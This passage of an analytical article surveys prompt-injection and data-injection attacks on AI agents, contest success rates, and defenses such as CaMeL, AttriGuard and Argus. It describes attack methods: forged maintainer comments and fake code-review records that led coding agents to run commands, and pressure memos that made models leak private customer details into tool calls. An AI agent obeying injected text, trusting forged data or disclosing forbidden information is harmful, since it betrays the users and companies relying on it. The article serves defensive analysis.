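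The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they didn't need reconnaissance like Zenity's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 seems right for an average contestant but not for an expert, because it includes beginners' attempts and every failed draft. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker who has already found text that works is therefore much more likely to succeed than the 0.5% rate suggests.

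Such text can also be reused. Of 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and the Claude and GPT models did best. The organizers hid the models' names from contestants, so favoritism in the attacks is unlikely. The results are also becoming outdated. In the reruns, 16% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the leading companies have released stronger models since then.

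### Private data in permitted tool calls

Most of these tests check whether an agent does something its user didn't want. An agent can also do what its user asked but include too much information. Dong, Lu and colleagues tested this with a made-up task in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026). A model had to prepare a product offer by calling a tool, and its prompt contained an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The model was allowed to see these details but not to put them in the call. In most runs, the prompt also included a memo, standing in for the attacker's text, which claimed that the offer required these details.

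The researchers tested five models once on each combination of six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy rule, for 24 calls per model and 120 in total. Half of the responses contained at least one of the four forbidden details, and those responses contained 3.25 of them on average. The share of responses with at least one forbidden detail ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

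A quarter of the calls included no privacy rule, so disclosures in those calls hardly count as violations. In the other 90 calls, the models disclosed something 40 times (44%). Under the strictest rule, which explicitly took priority over any memo, disclosures fell to 8 in 30 calls. All eight came from the three Claude models, and none came from the two DeepSeek models.

Even the 44% isn't purely an attack success rate, because it includes tests at the lowest level of pressure, which had no memo, only empty fields for the customer's details. Haiku's figure is also misleadingly low. The researchers' program could read only 14 of its 24 answers, and five of those 14 (36%) were disclosures. Dong and colleagues warn against using the results to rank AI companies.

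The program only recorded the calls, so no data leaked. The experiment exposes a weakness in ordinary permissions, which control whether an agent may use a tool but not what it may put into the call. The attack matches one kind of injection that He and colleagues describe, where the attacker changes only the content of a call that the task needs. A user who sees only the agent's final answer would have little reason to suspect an attack.

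### What happens over many attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, since another email or support ticket costs almost nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

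P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the formula gives the chance of at least one success as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table applies the formula to that rate and to the lowest and highest rates in the 2026 contest.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

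An attack may still succeed in use even if none did in testing. In the tests of auto mode that Anthropic paid for, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5. If those attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still have produced no successes about 5% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Because the tests repeated the same scenarios, they provide less evidence than 720 independent attacks would.

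Repeated attempts at an attack are rarely independent. When CAISI tried five attack tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, a 57% chance of success on each would have made the chance of success within 25 attempts almost exactly 100%.

Some tasks were harder than others, which probably explains the shortfall. If four tasks each succeed 71% of the time and a fifth never succeeds, the average success rate is 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, because repetition can't help with the fifth. Whenever an average mixes easy and hard targets, the formula overstates the chance of eventually getting into one chosen at random.

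Other kinds of dependence can raise or lower the result. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance with the next attempt, as contestants did when they reworked their text. A company that notices the first attempt may block the sender or disconnect the agent, so that later attempts fail. Successes can also cluster across companies, since text that works against a popular model may work against many of the companies that use it.

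### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

The same model can look fairly safe or quite vulnerable depending on the measure, even within one contest. The table reports Dziemian and colleagues' published results for the best and worst models in four ways.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met all the contest's conditions | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | 1–3% | About 16% |
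| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Reruns of attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude in the first row and about three times as vulnerable in the third. The second row matters most to a company that cares more about the harm than about whether the agent's answer concealed it.

The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt, submission or session. Contestants in 2026 could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. For the 2025 contest, dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%, but the published overall rate is 12.7%, apparently because that paper counts sessions instead of attempts. Much of the apparent fourfold improvement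 in safety, from 12.7% in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026, therefore comes from the different denominators.

Tests also define success differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest for human attackers, built on AgentDojo, in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The paper's automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task, so its human and automated results are not directly comparable. The contest also rewarded brevity as well as reliability, paying $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

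The organizers of the 2026 contest also switched off extended reasoning for most models, although many companies leave it on. In reruns with reasoning on, attacks on one model, Kimi K2, succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 35% with it off. That is too little evidence to adjust the other models' scores. Comparisons are most reliable between models that faced the same attacks under the same rules, and even then they apply only to those attacks.

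### Damage after a takeover

A success rate usually doesn't reflect how much harm each successful attack would do. In the 2026 contest, getting an agent to mark an important email as read counted the same as getting it to put a backdoor in a company's software. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across the tasks was 57%, but stealing files succeeded much less often than some of the other tasks, though it would do far more harm.

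CAISI was more concerned about a task in which the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program. This attack had a high success rate, and an attacker who can run programs on a computer can do many other things. A test that stops when the program starts can't measure those later steps. For example, UNC6426's cloud takeover after the Nx attack depended mostly on excessive permissions, which no test of a language model would measure.

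The simulations leave out a company's defenses as well as the damage an attack would cause. A real company may require approval for outgoing email, block unknown web addresses or notice the intrusion within minutes, and any of these could stop an attack that a test counts as a success. Public tests provide only the success rate. To estimate its losses, a company would also have to account for how many attempts to expect, what its agent can access and how long it would take to notice a takeover.

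## Ways to limit what a compromised agent can do

A company can try to stop attackers from taking control of its agents, as Microsoft did with its filter for Copilot Studio. It can also limit the damage attackers do when they succeed. Removing the command tool from Cline's issue agent would have done this.

### Training and filters

Model developers train their models to resist injection by showing them many examples of outside content that contains injected instructions and rewarding them for continuing the user's task. Some also teach models to recognize markers that separate instructions from data. This training works well against familiar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 standard AgentDojo attacks against GPT-5.2 with no other defense, and only 0.2% succeeded.

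A company can add a filter without changing the agent's model, but filters also block harmless text. He et al. found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 58% of ordinary tasks without a defense, and between 33% and 54% with one of six detection tools added, depending on the tool.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested 12 published defenses against attackers who knew how the defenses worked. Two of the defenses were for jailbreaks and the rest mainly for prompt injection. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed wordings, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. Most of the defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four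 of the defenses were filters, and three of those failed at that rate while the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had more advantages than most real ones. They had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters received each filter's score after every attempt. Someone who emails a company's agent usually learns much less, but an attacker can practice on a copy, as Zenity did with its replica of McKinsey's agent.

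Attack success also depends on the attacker's effort. Only 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but 96% of the attacks written for it in the study did. A similar search by He and colleagues, limited to 200 attempts per scenario, broke the same model in 25% of scenarios.

Filters are still worth having, according to the study, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. That seems right, since most of the injected text researchers have found on the public web is crude.

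### False data instead of false instructions

Choi and colleagues describe agent data injection, an attack in which the attacker falsifies information the agent relies on, such as who wrote a message or what a tool returned, without giving the agent any malicious instructions.

An email tool, for example, gives the model each message's sender, subject and text. The mail system supplies the sender's address, so the agent has some reason to trust it, but the text can contain anything. An attacker can format part of the text to look like a second message from a colleague. Ordinary software would not mistake this for a separate message, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends, but a language model has no such rules and may accept even a rough imitation.

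The difference from ordinary injection can be put in notation. Let M be the model, I its instructions, D_T the data it can trust and D_U the data it can't. The attacker's text, X, always arrives in D_U. An ordinary injection succeeds if the model behaves as though X were one of its instructions:

M(I, D_T, D_U + X) ≈ M(I + X, D_T, D_U)

Agent data injection succeeds if the model behaves as though X were trusted data:

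M(I, D_T, D_U + X) ≈ M(I, D_T + X, D_U)

Training a model to separate instructions from data does not stop an attacker from misleading an agent with false information, because the model correctly treats that information as data. A filter that looks for commands won't catch it, because it contains none. A check on whether the agent is still doing the user's task won't catch it either, because the agent is still doing that task.

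The researchers demonstrated the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one test, a stranger's comment on GitHub appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agents ran the command it recommended. In another, a false record of a code review led the agents to accept a malicious change they had never examined. All three agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanations repeated the false information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

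Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks on GPT-5.2 in a modified version of AgentDojo. A filter from Meta designed to detect injected instructions caught none of the attacks. The table shows the results for four other setups.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes added to the names of genuine data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
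| Rules that restrict tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

The codes make it hard to imitate a particular field, but an attacker can still add a false item to a list that the agent reads as a whole. For example, a false transaction can change the total the agent calculates for an account. CaMeL's strict mode was the only defense that stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks in that mode.

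### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep outside text from choosing an agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that contains the necessary tool calls. It does not see emails, web pages or other untrusted content.
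2. Ordinary software runs this program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted content, a second model reads the content and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
4. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the software applies the company's rules to the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

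Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker's message in the channel can't make the agent send a file as well, because the plan has no such step. The message might still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The label shows that the address came from a channel where other people can write, so a rule can stop the agent from sending the meeting time there.

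CaMeL can therefore stop some attacks that need only the tools the task already uses. Separating the two models would not be enough, because the attacker in this example changes a value, not the plan. But the same rule would also block the agent from using Bob's real address if it came from the channel, so the user would have to confirm the address or do without the agent.

An early assessment in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) was that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while interfering little with ordinary work. Later tests found much more interference. The table includes one of these tests, from *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) by Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, who built a rival defense.

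| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 38% | 58% |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 37% | 60% |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2, strict mode | 0% | 37% | 87% |
| Kashyap and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 45% | 77% | 98% |

CaMeL was also slow. In tests by He and colleagues using Gemini, it averaged 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 seconds for the unprotected agent.

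The 45% in the last row is partly due to differences in the test. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The agent also worked through a command line, and good rules are probably harder to write for a tool that can do almost anything than for one that only sends email.

The system also has to preserve the labels at every step. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the data injection attacks by Choi and colleagues succeeded. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value.

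CaMeL's rules look at one tool call at a time, so a plan may fail only at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan before the agent starts. A security team could require, for instance, that the agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval:

Always(disconnected(computer) ⇒ approved(computer))

The extension examines every path through the plan and sends any violation back to the planning model to fix. It simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it may reject some safe plans.

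A company can combine CaMeL with a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't stop an agent from sending secrets in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. But a company has to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL and then write the rules. CaMeL also suits some tasks badly, such as fixing bugs, because the agent often can't plan its work until it has read the bug report, which an outsider may have written.

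### AttriGuard: testing what caused an action

AttriGuard (He et al.) is designed for agents that need to read outside content before deciding what to do. It tests whether each proposed tool call follows from the user's request or from something the agent has read.

Their starting point is a comparison of two probabilities. Let p(c) be the probability that the agent makes tool call c after reading the original content. Let p₀(c) be the probability if the content still supplied facts but had no power to direct the agent. The influence of the content on the call is:

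CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

If the probability of the call falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, its natural log falls by about 0.1, and the user's request probably explains the call. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the log falls by 4.5, and the content is probably responsible.

Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a simpler test:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
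2. Another model rewrites the outside content to weaken its influence. It turns commands into statements about what the text contains and converts formatted data into ordinary sentences. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten content.
4. If it proposes the same call, AttriGuard lets the original call run. If it proposes the same tool with different inputs, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If it no longer proposes that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

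For example, a user might ask an agent to save notes from a web page that contains an injected request to message a stranger. After the rewriting, the agent should still save the notes but not send the message. The agent works from the original page, so the rewriting doesn't damage the notes.

None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on any of four models. AttriGuard's developers then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defense and 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of the scenarios with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against the best of three rival defenses on Gemini, it succeeded in 29.5%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not help the attacker against AttriGuard. These are good results, but they come from the defense's own developers and a small sample, and *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that such results often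 don't hold up when other people attack a defense.

AttriGuard interfered with ordinary work much less than CaMeL did. With AttriGuard, the agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks on Gemini, up from 58% without a defense, and 54% on Llama, down from 60%. The drop on Llama was largest in travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 tool calls. Each call is another chance for AttriGuard to block a legitimate action. Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard as without it.

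All the successful attacks tried to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, and looking there was a plausible part of the user's task. AttriGuard may therefore not stop an attack whose goal resembles the user's request.

He and colleagues also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside content determine what the agent does, such as completing a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. They did not test agent data injection. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so it might also preserve false ones.

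### Argus: enforcement by the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues put their defense, Argus, beneath the agent. Whatever a model has read, a program on its computer must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, before it can open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Argus checks these requests on Linux:

1. It records the request that the user typed, and a language model lists the files and servers that the request names. For each file, it notes whether the user asked to read, change or delete it. Argus discards permissions that the user's own words don't support.
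2. It follows the agent and every program that the agent starts.
3. It lets routine work proceed, such as reading ordinary files or changing files in the project folder. It holds riskier operations, including network connections, changes to files elsewhere and the deletion of existing files.
4. It compares each held operation with the user's request and a list of generally permitted destinations. If neither covers the operation, a second language model decides whether the task needs it.
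5. It stops only the program that attempted a forbidden operation. The agent can then try another way, but Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. If a program reads a stored password, Argus marks that program and any file it later writes. A marked program can't freely send data, even to a server that is generally permitted. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file contains an instruction to upload a cloud key. The agent can edit the code and download a package, but Argus stops the upload.

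The researchers tested four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The paper's overall averages mostly leave out one of its nine attack groups, so the attack columns below use the results for each group to cover all nine.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm | Tasks completed without Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
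|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 39% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28% | 5% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62% | 37% | 28% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Argus hardly reduced useful work, even for GLM-5.2, which had many false alarms, because an agent can usually recover when it loses one program. But more than a third of the attacks on two models still succeeded. Argus worked best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials, and worst against attacks that looked like ordinary work, such as reading a file or sending a web request. With GPT-5.1, for example, 80% of the attacks that arrived through search results still succeeded.

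Argus stopped 61% of the attacks on GPT-5.1, and CaMeL stopped 55%. This is weak evidence that Argus protects better, because the difference is eight scenarios and Argus's developers designed the test. The difference in completed tasks is more convincing, at 98% with Argus and 77% with CaMeL.

Argus's developers exclude from its scope attacks that need only permitted operations. If a user asks an agent to edit a report and an injection makes it insert false figures, at the kernel level this looks like the right program changing the right file. The same problem probably limits Argus for agents that work mainly through online services, like Zenity's replica. Argus can detect a connection to Salesforce, but not which customer's record the agent requests. Argus also follows only one agent and the programs it starts, so it could not connect the steps of an attack that passes between independent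 agents.

### The Rule of Two

Developers can also reduce the danger when they decide what an agent is for. In October 2025, Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes input that the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

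If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unsupervised. A person might have to approve its actions, for instance.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that can change things without sending data out.

The rule is easy to apply only if developers know everything an agent can reach. A developer who applied it to Cline's issue agent might have counted only two properties, because the agent's path to the release credentials ran through a shared cache. A group of agents can break the rule even if each agent follows it.

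An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts to a company's website may have no access to secrets, but an attacker could use it to publish false statements in the company's name.

### What the government agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treats the security of agents as part of ordinary computer security. Much of it consists of established measures, adapted to software that chooses its own actions:

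- **Least privilege.** An organization should apply this rule to every agent, and withdraw any extra access as soon as a subtask ends. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.
- **Short-lived credentials.** Keys should expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a key only at the moment it needs one.
- **Authorization for each action.** A central system should check the agent's identity and permissions at every request. If the organization checks only at startup, an attacker can exploit a permission that should no longer apply.
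- **Monitoring.** The organization should record the agent's tool calls, permission changes and internal steps, and store the logs where the agent can't alter them. It should compare the agent's own reports with independent records.
- **Human approval.** A person should approve actions that are costly to get wrong, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, and should not leave that to the agent.

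The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to expand their access gradually. They prioritize containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency. The guidance doesn't measure how much each recommendation helps, so each organization has to work that out for its own agents.

### The purchasing agent, one measure at a time

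The agencies give a useful example for working out how to limit what a compromised agent can do. In it, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent through a compromised tool. The company had reviewed the agent's access only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents had come to trust the agent's output.

Each row of the table adds one measure to those in the rows above it. The agencies give no amounts or detailed rules for the example, so the ones in the table are assumptions.

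| Measure added | What changes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can edit any contract and approve any payment | Redirect large payments, rewrite contracts and send email in the company's name |
| Least privilege | The agent can approve up to $20,000 a day, but can't edit contracts or email outsiders | Approve false payments within the limit, and collect any contract terms that the agent passes to the compromised tool |
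| Short-lived credentials | Each key expires when the agent finishes a task | Misuse the agent whenever it calls the tool, but not use a stolen key later |
| Authorization for each action | A separate system checks each payment against an employee's order and the supplier's bank details on file | Trigger payment for a genuine order too early, for example by reporting that missing goods have arrived |
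| Monitoring | Staff receive alerts about unusual payments, based on logs the agent can't change | Keep the payments looking normal, or act before anyone responds |
| Human approval | An employee must approve every payment over $1,000 | Stay below $1,000, or mislead the employee with false information |
| Low-risk tasks only | The agent drafts orders, and employees handle all approvals and payments | Put false information in the drafts, and see whatever the agent passes to the tool |

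Requiring authorization for each action reduces theft the most in this example. Once payments can go only to bank accounts on file, the attacker has to control an approved supplier, or work with one, to make any money. This protection fails if the agent can also change the bank details, so the company has to give that job to someone else.

Least privilege and monitoring work well together. If the agent can approve at most L dollars a day and the company takes d days to discover the fraud, the most it can lose in false payments is:

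maximum loss = L × d

With a limit of $20,000 a day and a monthly review of the accounts, the company could lose $600,000 in 30 days. If an alert led staff to stop the agent within two days, it could lose $40,000. Neither the limit nor the alert requires the model to recognize an attack.

The false delivery report attack needs only the tools the task already uses. CaMeL could refuse the payment if the company had labeled the compromised tool's output as untrusted, but if the company had trusted the tool, the false report would carry a trusted label. AttriGuard might let the payment through, because the user asked the agent to pay for delivered goods. Argus would detect only a permitted connection to the finance system. A better defense would be to confirm the delivery from a source the tool can't influence, such as the warehouse's own records.

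### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

People become careless when they have to approve too many actions, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. If the purchasing company required approval for every $20 order, its employees would probably start approving orders without reading them. That would weaken the check on large payments too. Saving approval for actions with serious consequences, as the agencies advise, avoids much of this problem.

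The employee also needs reliable information. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one automated check referred 14 of the 108 data injection attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one. The other 13 explanations would have misdirected the reviewer. An employee who approves a payment should therefore see the original order, along with the supplier, account and amount from the finance system, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

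Other defenses reduce the agent's usefulness directly. A company whose agent completes 87 of every 100 tasks may not accept one that completes 37, even if it's much safer. The company could instead use strict data tracking for payments, where the steps are predictable and a mistake is expensive, and lighter checks for summarizing public news.

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is the hardest to follow because it rules out many of the jobs companies most want agents to do. Customer service usually involves personal records, and software development involves private code. AI Now goes further and advises against using agents for cyber defense at all. The agencies also recommend controls for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some organizations to use agents for riskier work.

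The advice is still a sensible starting point, since none of the defenses tested so far stops every kind of attack without greatly reducing the useful work an agent can do. The purchasing company could begin with an agent that only drafts orders. It could then submit some false orders to test how quickly employees notice them, and use the result to decide whether the agent should approve small repeat purchases.
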